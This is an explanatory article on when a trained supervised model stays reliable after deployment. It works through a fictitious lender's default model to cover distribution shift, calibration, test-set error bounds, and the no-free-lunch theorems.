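# When a trained model can be relied on for new cases, new populations and new decisions

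## What must stay the same for a trained model to keep working?

In supervised learning, a computer fits a rule to past cases with known answers, and people use that rule to answer the same question about new cases. Spam filters work this way, as do many credit scores and many programs that read medical scans. The fitted rule is called a supervised model, and deployment is its use on real cases whose answers nobody knows yet. A model has usually done well on past cases before deployment. Whether it does as well on new ones depends largely on things outside the model: what the question means, how people record the cases, and which cases turn up.

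### From past answers to a rule

Each past case pairs an input, X, with an answer, or label, Y. The input is everything on record about the case that the model may use. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, give the examples of an email, described by its words and labelled as spam or not, and a loan client, described by a payment record and labelled "safe" or "risky". The designers choose the inputs and the possible answers, and a learning algorithm then picks a rule, f, that maps X to Y.

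To pick a rule, the algorithm needs a measure of how bad a wrong answer is, and this measure is the loss. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a numerical answer, such as a person's weight, a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. The average loss over the n past cases is the empirical risk, in the vocabulary of *Machine Learning* (2025), and training is largely a search for a rule that makes it small:

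$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The user of the model cares about a different average, the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population of cases, including future ones. The risk can only be estimated, because the correct answers for most cases are unknown.

The rule's score on the cases used to fit it is a poor estimate of how it will do on new ones, since a flexible enough rule can reproduce the cases it was fitted to one by one. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, mention the extreme case of a deep neural network trained on pure noise, which will fit the noise very well and then fail on anything new. Practitioners therefore fit the rule to a training set and use a held-out test set only to estimate its error. A developer who looks at the test results, adjusts the model and tests again has in effect started training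 on the test set, and the test will then underestimate the model's error. Even when the developer avoids this, holding out a test set leaves fewer cases to learn from.

*Statistical Learning*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes, uses a made-up survey of 200 town residents. A formula that predicts weight from height, exercise and calories is fitted to the data on 160 of them and tested on the other 40. The average squared error is 100 in both groups, so a typical prediction is off by about 10 pounds. In a hypothetical follow-up on every resident taller than seven feet, the squared error is 500 for each. This does not prove the formula wrong, because an average error describes a particular mix of people, and this mix includes too few people that tall to move the average.

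### The lender and its mistakes

In this fictitious example, a lender makes small personal loans and wants to predict whether each applicant will default within 12 months. The input X holds gross income, existing debts, type of employment and missed payments over the past two years. The answer Y is "yes" if the borrower falls 90 days behind within the 12 months. For several years the lender approved everyone who applied, so it knows the answer for every past applicant, which real lenders rarely do. It fits a model to 40,000 of these loans and holds out 10,000 for the test.

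The model gives each applicant a probability of default, and the lender flags for refusal anyone whose probability is at or above a threshold of 20%. The results for every 1,000 applicants in the test set are as follows.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model is wrong about 120 people in 1,000, an error rate of 12%. A rule that flagged nobody would be wrong about only 100, so the error rate alone is a bad guide to whether the model is useful. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 70 of 100 defaulters, or 70%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 70 of 160, or 44%, so more than half of the people this lender turns away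 would have repaid.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the lender lowers it to 10%, sensitivity might rise to 85% while specificity drops to 78%, so the lender would catch 15 more defaulters but refuse 108 more good customers. The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs, and Scantamburlo and colleagues note that these costs can differ a good deal.

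Two further measures assess the scores themselves and need no threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; the lender's model reaches 0.87. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of 100 applicants with a score of 20%, about 20 default. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a programming error halved every score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but applicants would default at twice the predicted rate. With its threshold still at 20%, the lender would flag only people whose real risk was 40% or more.

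### Two conditions

The lender can expect the same 12% among new applicants only if two conditions hold. The first is contextual regularity, which means that the question, the way people record the cases, and the process that links a case to its right answer are the same in use as in training. The second is statistical regularity, which means that each kind of case makes up the same proportion of cases in use as in the training data.

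A little algebra shows why these two conditions are enough, and why they are separate. Sort the applicants into kinds by their recorded input x. Let P(x) be the share of applicants of that kind and e(x) the model's error rate on them. Then

$$\text{overall error}=\sum_{x}P(x)\,e(x)$$

The rule is fixed, so e(x) depends only on how often each answer goes with input x. Contextual regularity keeps every e(x) the same, and statistical regularity keeps the weights P(x) the same. If both hold, the weighted sum can change only by chance. The lender's applicants can be split into two broad groups. Salaried applicants make up 80%, with an error rate of 8%, and self-employed applicants make up 20%, with an error rate of 28%. The weighted sum is 6.4 + 5.6 = 12%.

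Suppose first that next month's applicants come through the same branches, fill in the same form and live in the same economy. Both conditions hold, and the error rate is again near 12%. In a batch of 1,000 applicants, chance alone can easily move the rate by a percentage point or two in either direction.

If the lender's accountants redefine default as 30 days behind instead of 90, the same sorts of people still apply in the same proportions and get the same scores, but the outcome being predicted has changed. Only contextual regularity has failed. If 180 applicants in 1,000 now count as defaulters, and the model had flagged 30 of the 80 new ones, errors rise to 140, sensitivity falls from 70% to 56%, and the average predicted risk of 10% is well below the observed 18%. But positive predictive value rises from 44% to 63%, so a manager who watched only that number would conclude that the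 model had improved. A steep rise in interest rates could do similar damage without a change in the definition, because the same income and debts would then go with more defaults.

If the lender advertises on a website for freelancers, the self-employed share of applicants might rise from 20% to 50%. If the newcomers resemble the earlier self-employed applicants and repay as they did, only statistical regularity fails. The error rates stay at 8% for salaried applicants and 28% for the self-employed, but the overall error rate rises to 18%. The model still gives the same form the same score. Had the advertising instead brought in salaried people and raised their share to 90%, the overall error rate would have fallen to 10%. So when this condition fails, the old average may no longer apply, but the new one can be better. The failure can also be harmless. Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*,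 imagines a program that reads handwritten digits, where the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images. If that pixel has no bearing on which digit it is, the change doesn't matter.

Both conditions fail when the lender takes the model abroad. The new country has more self-employed people, its credit bureau keeps missed payments on file for five years instead of two, and its bankruptcy law is gentler on debtors. The lender therefore can't rely on the 12% there. It could learn the new proportions from the application forms alone, but it would need local loans with known outcomes to learn the new error rates, and those outcomes take 12 months to arrive.

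### The standard terms

"Contextual regularity" and "statistical regularity" are not standard terms. The nearest published pair is the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's two conditions for machine learning, "learnable regularity" and "contextual invariance", as reported by Fagan (2022) in *The Un-Modeled World*. Contextual invariance is close to contextual regularity. Fagan illustrates it with the board game go. If a champion could change the rules so that captures happened only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the go program AlphaGo until its makers retrained it. Learnable regularity is a poorer match for statistical regularity, because it means that there is a pattern to find and does not require equal proportions. The freelancer example does not clearly fit either of Valiant's conditions.

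Statisticians speak of distributions instead. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of input and answer, and it splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

Statistical regularity corresponds to an unchanged P(X), contextual regularity to an unchanged P(Y|X), and the two together to an unchanged joint distribution. Textbooks usually assume both in one line. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution as the population. *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, by Spelda and Stritecky, uses a version from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, in which one fixed distribution supplies the cases and one fixed conditional distribution supplies their labels. Any change in the joint distribution is a distribution shift, of which there are several types.

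The two vocabularies match less closely than the formula suggests, because whether a shift appears in P(X) or P(Y|X) depends on what the lender records. Suppose half of a group of applicants with identical forms are warehouse workers, who default 5% of the time, and half are seasonal hotel staff, who default 15% of the time, so the overall rate is 10%. If hotel staff become 80% of the group, the rate rises to 13%. A lender that does not record industry will see more defaults for the same input and think that P(Y|X) has changed, while a lender that records it will see only a change in P(X). Corfield makes the general point that data result from decisions about what to record, so a different choice of variables can make a shift appear or disappear. Some apparent failures of contextual regularity are therefore failures of statistical regularity in an unrecorded variable.

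A randomly chosen test set will not reveal any of these failures. As the machine-learning researcher Bottou (2020) puts it, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" People collect data at different times, in different places and with different biases, then shuffle the records and treat them as draws from one source. When the lender shuffles several years of loans before the split, every year and every branch ends up in both the training set and the test set. The shuffling itself makes the two conditions hold between those sets. The 12% is therefore a fair estimate of how the model would do on more loans from the same years, but next year's loans may differ.

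### The inference behind deployment

A lender who relies on a model assumes that next year's applicants will behave like earlier ones. The philosopher David Hume asked in 1748 what could justify this kind of assumption. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he asked whether other bread must nourish him in the future because the bread he ate before did. Logic alone cannot show that it must, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and anyone can imagine trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Experience cannot show it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what needs to be proved. Hume did not deny that people reason this way, as Henderson stresses in *The Problem of Induction*, and he attributed it to habit. Wolpert proved a version of this result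 for machine learning in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*. He showed that a priori reasoning alone cannot link a good fit on the training set to a low error outside it, so anyone who uses a fitted model in the real world is assuming something about the physical universe.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that the person who deploys the model makes that assumption. They describe two tiers of induction. In the machine's tier, the model generalises from training cases to other cases, and the test set measures how well. In the human tier, a person infers that the deployment environment is uniform with the test data. The measured accuracy holds beyond the test set only if that inference is correct, and the test set contains no evidence about whether it is. They call this arrangement a "fragile contract", and they argue that nobody can show it to be reliable without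 the circular reasoning that Hume identified. In their view, one can still show that a choice of method is optimal given the record so far. They rely on a scheme by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that weights rival prediction methods by their past success. After n rounds with m methods, the scheme's success rate trails that of the best method by at most 1.78√(ln m / n), however the world behaves. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the gap is at most about 8.5 percentage points. This guarantee doesn't assume uniformity, but it would not help the lender much, because all ten methods may be bad and each round requires a true answer, which the lender gets only after a year.

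It is also doubtful that deploying a model depends on a belief as broad as the uniformity of nature. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) finds it highly implausible that users of learning algorithms rely on a general belief that the world is favorable to learning, and says their assumptions are normally local to the case at hand. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, adds that uniformity alone would be too vague to license a prediction, since tomorrow's skies may be blue like today's while its apples, unlike today's, have no seeds. These arguments don't refute Hume, because a local assumption about next year's borrowers is still an assumption about the future. But they do seem right about practice, and they make it clearer what the lender has to defend. It must defend the claims that default still means 90 days, that the form still asks for gross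 income, that about a fifth of applicants are still self-employed, and that people with a given income and given debts still repay as they used to. An analyst could check the first three in an afternoon. Full evidence on the fourth arrives 12 months late, and until then the lender is relying on its own judgment of the economy.

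## In what ways can deployment differ from training?

When a model starts to do worse, the joint distribution of inputs and answers, P(X,Y), has usually changed. The consequences depend on which part changed. Some changes leave the true probability of each answer given the input the same, while others make nearly all the model's probabilities wrong without affecting how it ranks applicants.

### Two ways to split the joint distribution

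The joint distribution splits into P(X) and P(Y|X), as before, but it also splits into P(Y) and P(X|Y):

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The first product combines the mix of applicants with the default rate for each kind of applicant. The second combines the overall default rate with what defaulters and repayers each put on the application form. The two products are equal, but each has a different conditional part that might stay fixed while something else changes.

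Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). The lender caused one by advertising to freelancers. More self-employed people applied, but they repaid as self-employed people always had. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures taken on sunny days and then used in rain and snow, which change how the pictures look but not what counts as a car.

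Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs within each label, P(X|Y), stays fixed. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, imagine a program that is trained to read handwritten decimal digits and then used only on binary numbers. The digits 2 to 9 disappear, but the zeros and ones look the same as they did in training.

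In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. González and colleagues use a classification that requires both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) to change. Many writers require only a change in P(Y|X), but that definition is too wide because it also covers most cases of label shift, where P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same.

| | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ |
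|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | fixed | usually changes | usually changes |
| Label shift | changes | usually changes | changes | fixed |
| Concept shift | may change | changes | may change | changes |

The terminology is inconsistent. Label shift has at least seven other names, including prior probability shift, target shift and global drift. People who study changes over time tend to say "drift" where others say "shift".

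### When only the proportions change

Suppose the lender improves its model, which now flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of repayers. (All the lender's figures are invented.) So far 10% of its applicants have defaulted, but it then opens in a region where only 2% do. On paper, defaulters there look like defaulters elsewhere, and repayers look like repayers elsewhere, so this is label shift. The results for every 1,000 applicants are as follows:

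| | 10% default | 2% default |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Repayers flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| All flagged | 170 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both regions, but nearly half of the people the lender refused in the old region would have defaulted, compared with one in seven in the new region. The overall error rate falls slightly, from 11% to 10.2%, so a manager who tracked accuracy would not notice this change.

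Bayes' rule, which turns P(X|Y) into P(Y|X), shows what happens to each score. It is easiest to follow in odds, where 1 stands for default and 0 for repayment:

$$\frac{P(Y{=}1\mid x)}{P(Y{=}0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid Y{=}1)}{P(x\mid Y{=}0)}\times\frac{P(Y{=}1)}{P(Y{=}0)}$$

Label shift changes the second fraction on the right but not the first. Here the second falls from 1/9 to 1/49, so everyone's odds of default fall to 9/49, or about 18%, of what they were. If the scores were well calibrated in the old region, an applicant with a score of 20% now has a real risk of about 4%, and one with a score of 50% has a risk of about 16%. To keep refusing only people whose real risk is at least 20%, the lender would have to raise its threshold to about 58%. The order of the applicants stays the same, so the AUROC does not change and cannot be used to detect the problem. González and colleagues point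 out that a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated for two populations that differ in this way.

Label shift is hard to classify under the two conditions. The proportion of borrowers who default changes, while the question, the form and the definition of default stay the same, so it looks like a failure of statistical regularity alone. But the change in proportion also changes P(Y|X), and a fixed P(Y|X) was supposed to be the mathematical counterpart of contextual regularity. A lender that has checked its form and definitions therefore still needs to check its probabilities.

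Label shift is also covariate shift in the exceptional case where the input fully determines the label. If no application form could come from both a defaulter and a repayer, each form's true probability of default would be 0 or 1, and a change in the proportion of defaulters would not alter it. This is nearly true of clearly written digits, but not of loan applications.

### Causes and effects

If the default rate falls from 10% to 2%, whether the lender needs to rescale its scores depends on why the rate fell. If the new region just has richer applicants, and people with a given income and debts repay as they did before, the fall comes from covariate shift and a score of 20% still means a 20% chance of default. If the fall comes from label shift, the same score means a 4% chance.

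Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the direction of causation can help predict which kind of shift to expect. They assume that the process by which a cause produces its effect is independent of the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. When the inputs X cause the answer Y, that process is P(Y|X), and a change in the inputs suggests covariate shift. Their example is using a genetic sequence to predict how cells will splice it. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery is probably much the same. When the answer causes the inputs, the process is P(X|Y). For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the marks on the page. People may start writing more 7s without changing how they write them, which suggests label shift. Diagnosis from symptoms works the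 same way, because the disease produces the symptoms.

This is a reason to expect one type of shift, but not proof that it will occur in a particular case. The argument assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both input and answer. It also seems safer for cells than for borrowers, who may change what they put on the form once they learn how the lender scores it. Even if P(Y|X) stays fixed, the fitted rule may need to change. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that training on limited data may favour a simple rule that fits well where the training cases were plentiful but badly where the new cases fall.

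Many records include both causes and effects of the outcome a model predicts. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking, which is a cause, and weight loss, which is an effect. If a health service screens more people, it finds cancers earlier, in patients who have lost less weight. The relationship between weight loss and cancer in the data then changes, even though smoking is as dangerous as before.

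The lender's form also mixes causes and effects. Income and debts affect whether a person can repay, whereas missed payments are largely a symptom of money trouble that has already begun. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018), a paper on inputs of both kinds, explains that under covariate shift the change of setting may act on the causes but not directly on the effects. It also calls covariate shift an untestable assumption with hidden causal assumptions. The lender's move abroad violates the assumption about effects, because the credit bureau there keeps missed payments on file for longer.

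### How the relation itself changes

Sometimes the process behind the answer changes. A patient may develop resistance to a drug, so that the same dose does less. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) found from COVID-19 records that respiratory failure was less closely associated with COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant arrived. Their method keeps the old model and fits it to the new data with a correction that uses as few inputs as possible. The lender would face a similar change if interest rates rose steeply. But P(Y|X) can also change for reasons that have little to do with how diseases or debts work.

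One such reason is a change in a variable that nobody recorded. The lender's hotel staff, who defaulted more often than warehouse workers with identical forms, were a simple case. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, study a harder one, in which the unrecorded variable U affects both the inputs and the answer. Statisticians call such a variable a hidden confounder. The relation that the model sees is an average over its values:

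$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{u}P(Y\mid X,u)\,P(u\mid X)$$

Even if every P(Y|X,u) stays fixed, a change in how common each u is will change the weights, and therefore P(Y|X). It can also change P(X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) at the same time. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting which households receive food stamps, where a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who gets the stamps. In one of their simulations, Y rose with X within every setting, but a model they fitted to the pooled data predicted that Y would fall as X rose. They found changes in all four distributions in each of eight real datasets, which they interpret as a sign of hidden confounding. That is plausible, but a redefined answer or a redesigned form could cause the same changes.

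In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data, deliberately leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. When they added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginians, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, so most of the apparent change in the relation between the inputs and employment came from leaving out education.

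Unless researchers removed a variable themselves, they have to guess which one is missing, and the data may not help. Barboza and colleagues describe patients who are more likely to receive a treatment, and less likely to recover, when their disease is severe. If severe cases become more common, the link between treatment and recovery in the data may change even though the treatment works as well as before. Without a record of severity, observational data alone cannot show that the treatment's effect has stayed the same.

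A field can also keep its name while its contents change. Butler and colleagues mention models trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then given figures that patients report themselves. They also imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. The hospital has to calibrate the measurements, since giving some training cases more weight does not fix the problem. Software faults can also change a field's contents. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a data-processing job that fails and fills a field with empty values.

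Suppose the lender's form starts to ask for net income instead of gross. Someone who used to write 3,000 a month now writes 2,300, and the model scores that person as if their gross pay were 2,300. It overstates the risk, although nothing about the applicant has changed. González and colleagues class a damaged sensor as a source of covariate shift, which seems wrong in most cases. Under covariate shift, the probability of each answer given a particular reading stays the same. A sensor that reads low usually changes that probability, because it gives one kind of case the reading that used to belong to another.

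The definition of the outcome a model predicts can also change. In 2016, the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced the inflammatory markers used to define sepsis in Sepsis-2 with signs of organ dysfunction. A model trained on the older labels predicts a diagnosis that hospitals using the new criteria no longer record. COVID-19 had no code in the international list of diagnoses until April 2020, and earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The lender's switch from 90 days behind to 30 is the same kind of change. These changes are usually dated and documented, so they should be the easiest to find, provided someone tells the people who run the model.

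In law, the standard for a right answer can change without notice. A program trained on decided cases learns a rule that fits them. The next court may follow that rule, but it may also narrow it, add a new exception, or drop it because society's values have changed. Its ruling then becomes the right answer and a guide for later cases, unless a higher court reverses it. In 1971, the US Supreme Court upheld death sentences that juries had imposed without guiding standards. A year later, in *Furman v. Georgia*, it set such sentences aside, and Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that precedent must give way to changing values. Training on more cases from before 1972 would only have strengthened the wrong prediction. The old cases also remain in the training data, with answers that no court would now give, and identifying them takes legal expertise.

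### Cases unlike any in the training data

A comparison between the old relation and the new one requires cases that occur in both sets of data. Overlap is the condition that every kind of case met in deployment also occurs in the training data. The definition of a conditional probability shows what goes wrong without it:

$$P(Y\mid X=x)=\frac{P(X=x,\,Y)}{P(X=x)}$$

If no pensioner has ever applied to the lender, both the top and the bottom of this fraction are zero for pensioners in the training distribution, so P(Y|X) is undefined for them. We therefore can't ask whether it has changed, and neither "covariate shift" nor "concept shift" properly describes their arrival. The model still gives every pensioner a score by extending the pattern that fits other people, but the 40,000 past loans provide no evidence about whether that pattern holds for pensioners. The car detector has the same problem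 in snow. What counts as a car hasn't changed, but the training pictures don't show what cars look like under snow. Groups that appear only in the training data are harmless, because they add nothing to the error in deployment.

In practice overlap is a matter of degree. With a dozen numerical inputs, hardly any new applicant matches an old one exactly, so the lender has to decide how similar past applicants must be to count, and whether there were enough of them. Cai and colleagues show the difference between having few similar cases and having none with two more employment models. They trained the first only on people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate for the general population. Collecting data on older people raised this to 73%. They trained the second on data that oversampled the young but included some older people, and it was 69% accurate. Giving more weight to those older people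 raised its accuracy to 80%. Reweighting couldn't have helped the first model, because its original data included no one over 25.

### Dividing up a drop in accuracy

Several of these changes can happen at once, and the lender wants to know how much each one worsens the model's performance. Cai and colleagues compare the old relation with the new one only on the kinds of case found in both datasets. Suppose the lender finds the following after its move abroad.

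| Applicants | Share before | Share after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 30% | 8% | 10% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 60% | 28% | 30% |
| Pensioners | 0% | 10% | – | 40% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 12% | 25% |

The error rate has risen by 13 points. To divide them up, the lender takes the smaller of each group's two shares, which gives 30, 20 and 0, and scales these up to 100%. The shared mix is then 60% salaried and 40% self-employed. On this mix the old error rates average 16% and the new ones 18%, so

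$$25-12=\underbrace{(16-12)}_{\text{harder familiar cases}}+\underbrace{(18-16)}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{(25-18)}_{\text{new or rarer cases}}$$

The lender loses four points because difficult but familiar applicants have become more common, two because the model now does worse on the same kinds of applicants, and seven because of applicants who were rare or absent before. Cai and colleagues prefer a smoother formula for the shared mix, which would give 59% and 41% here. They concede that the line between the four points and the seven is partly arbitrary. When there are many inputs, they train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones and give the most weight to cases it cannot identify as either. The method needs new cases with known answers.

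Other methods introduce the changes one at a time, so the results depend on the order. Suppose the self-employed share rises from 20% to 50% and the error rate for that group rises from 28% to 40%, so that the overall error rate doubles from 12% to 24%. If the lender counts the change of mix first, the mix accounts for six points of the increase and the changed relation for the other six. If it counts the changed relation first, the relation accounts for 2.4 points and the mix for 9.6. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) tests first for a change in the composition of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes whatever remains to concept shift, including anything the earlier steps missed.

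Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average over all the possible orders instead of choosing one, using a rule from game theory known as the Shapley value. For the lender, this gives 7.8 points to the mix and 4.2 to the relation. They tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on hospitals in the South. To create a known shift, they had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data. The method attributed 29.5% of the loss to age, and adding older patients to the training data cut the loss by 36.6%.

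Averaging settles the order, but someone still has to list the things that can change. In this method the list comes from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which the analyst has to supply. Zhang and colleagues show why it matters with a model that predicts Y as φX, where φ is a fixed number. In one version of the example Y has mean μ₁ and X is Y plus random noise. In the other X has mean μ₁ and Y is X plus random noise. If the mean moves to μ₂, the average squared error changes by the same amount in both:

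$$\Delta=(1-\phi)^2\,(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$$

If the label Y causes the features X, the whole change is attributed to P(Y) and is called label shift. If X causes Y, it is attributed to P(X) and is called covariate shift. The size of the drop in performance is not enough to tell which is right, and in general neither is observational data on X and Y.

The same choice affects their results on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. They drew the arrow from image to label, because pathologists produce the labels by looking at the images, and found that most of the accuracy lost between hospitals came from changes in P(X). But Schölkopf and colleagues' argument about handwriting would support an arrow from tumour to image. The analyst would then have to divide the same loss between differences in how common tumours are at each hospital and differences in how tissue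 with and without tumours looks there.

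## What can theory guarantee, with the conditions and without them?

If contextual and statistical regularity both hold, a test set bounds the gap between a model's true error and its measured error, for any model and any prediction task. If either condition fails, the lender needs a further assumption about how its new applicants relate to its old ones, and the old data cannot confirm that assumption.

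### When both conditions hold

The lender's model was wrong about 12% of its 10,000 test cases. (The lender's figures are again invented.) The true error rate, R, may be higher or lower, because chance decided which applicants ended up in the test set. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the gap between R and the measured rate, R̂. Suppose the n test cases are independent draws from the population on which the lender will use the model, and had no influence on its training. Then for any margin ε,

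$$P\big(|\hat R-R|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 test cases and 1.4 points with 10,000. The larger test puts the lender's true error between 10.6% and 13.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

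The formula is the same for a two-line rule and a neural network with billions of parameters. It is also conservative, because it must hold even for an error rate of 50%, where chance variation is greatest. For a rate near 12%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of only about 0.6 percentage points.

The formula needs a correction if the lender uses the test cases to choose the best of several models, since one of them may do well by luck. With M candidates, the lender can allow each one an equal share of the 5% risk. With 95% confidence, every candidate's measured error is then within

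$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error. With 10,000 test cases, the margin is 2.0 points for a hundred candidates and 3.0 points for a million. The lender must fix the candidates in advance. In practice, choosing among them seems to cost little. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that picking a learning algorithm by cross-validation, which holds out different parts of the data in turn, caused little overfitting even with many algorithms to pick from.

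The shares of the risk need not be equal. Goldblum and colleagues use a version in which each possible rule h gets a share P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data:

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This bound holds even when error is measured on the training cases. If rules with shorter descriptions get larger shares, a rule that takes K bits to write down can have a share of about 2⁻ᴷ. With the lender's 40,000 training loans, the true error exceeds the training error by at most 9.3 points for a 1,000-bit rule and 26 points for an 8,000-bit rule. A lender with a test set doesn't need this bound, but it gives one precise sense in which simple rules are safer.

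### What the guarantee leaves out

Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average, so it doesn't give the chance that the model is wrong about a particular applicant. For a subgroup, the margin depends on the subgroup's own size. It is 3.0 points for the 2,000 self-employed people in the test set. If the test set includes 100 farmers, their margin is 13.6 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) warns that a good average can hide a small group for which the model fails. Here, the model could be wrong about all 100 farmers and add only one point to the overall error rate.

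The test cases must also be independent. A thousand loans to workers at one factory are not a thousand separate pieces of evidence, because if the factory closes, many of the borrowers will default together. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would be as informative as the cases at hand. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, bounds it for daily data from an economy that switches at random between calm and crisis. The method cuts the record into blocks long enough to be nearly independent, then counts blocks instead of days. The length of a block is

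$$b=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(nC)}{g}\right\rceil$$

where g is the sum of the two daily switching probabilities and C is g divided by the smaller of them. If a calm day has a 1% chance of turning into a crisis and a crisis day a 4% chance of turning calm, g is 0.05 and C is 5. A record of 2,000 days then makes only ten blocks of 185 days. Ten independent cases would give a Hoeffding margin of 43 points, which is close to no guarantee at all. This is a worst-case count, and most real estimates will do better.

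A different problem, leakage, occurs when the test data contain information that the model won't have in use. Suppose the lender's files include the date of the last call from its debt collectors. Defaulters get these calls and most other borrowers don't, so the field predicts default almost perfectly in both the training set and the test set. The field is always blank for a new applicant. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but to a population of old files that already partly record the outcome.

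Two models can have the same score on the test set and behave differently in use. Suppose one of the lender's models relies mainly on missed payments and another mainly on postcode, and both are wrong 12% of the time. If a new employer then moves into a poor district, the second model will do worse there, while the first may not. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models scored almost the same on ordinary test data but differed on harder tests, such as eye images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The guarantee still covers each model with the same score for as long as both conditions hold. But the test score gives the lender no reason to prefer one of them, and the choice matters when a condition fails.

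### No free lunch

A test set can reveal how good a model is, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that, without assumptions about the problem, nobody can guarantee that training will produce a good one.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple version by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen the right answer for m of the inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit everything seen so far. For any unseen input, exactly one in k of those rules gives each possible answer. In their example, the inputs and answers are the numbers 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes with 4, 8 with 8, and 11 with 11. What goes with 0? About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and some 15 quintillion of them support each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess f(x)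 = x and answer 0. But the rule

$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

fits just as well and gives 9. (The "mod 19" means that only the remainder after division by 19 counts.)

If every rule is equally likely, no learner can beat guessing on unseen inputs. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the expected error of any algorithm as (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of possible answers. That is 50% for a yes-or-no question and about 95% for the 19 numbers. In another version of the theorem, which doesn't average over rules, every learner has some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) derives this version from a basic result of learning theory. The usual guarantees for training hold relative to a restricted family of rules, and the family of all possible rules is too large to have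 such a guarantee. So the theory can justify how a learner searches a family, but someone still has to choose the family.

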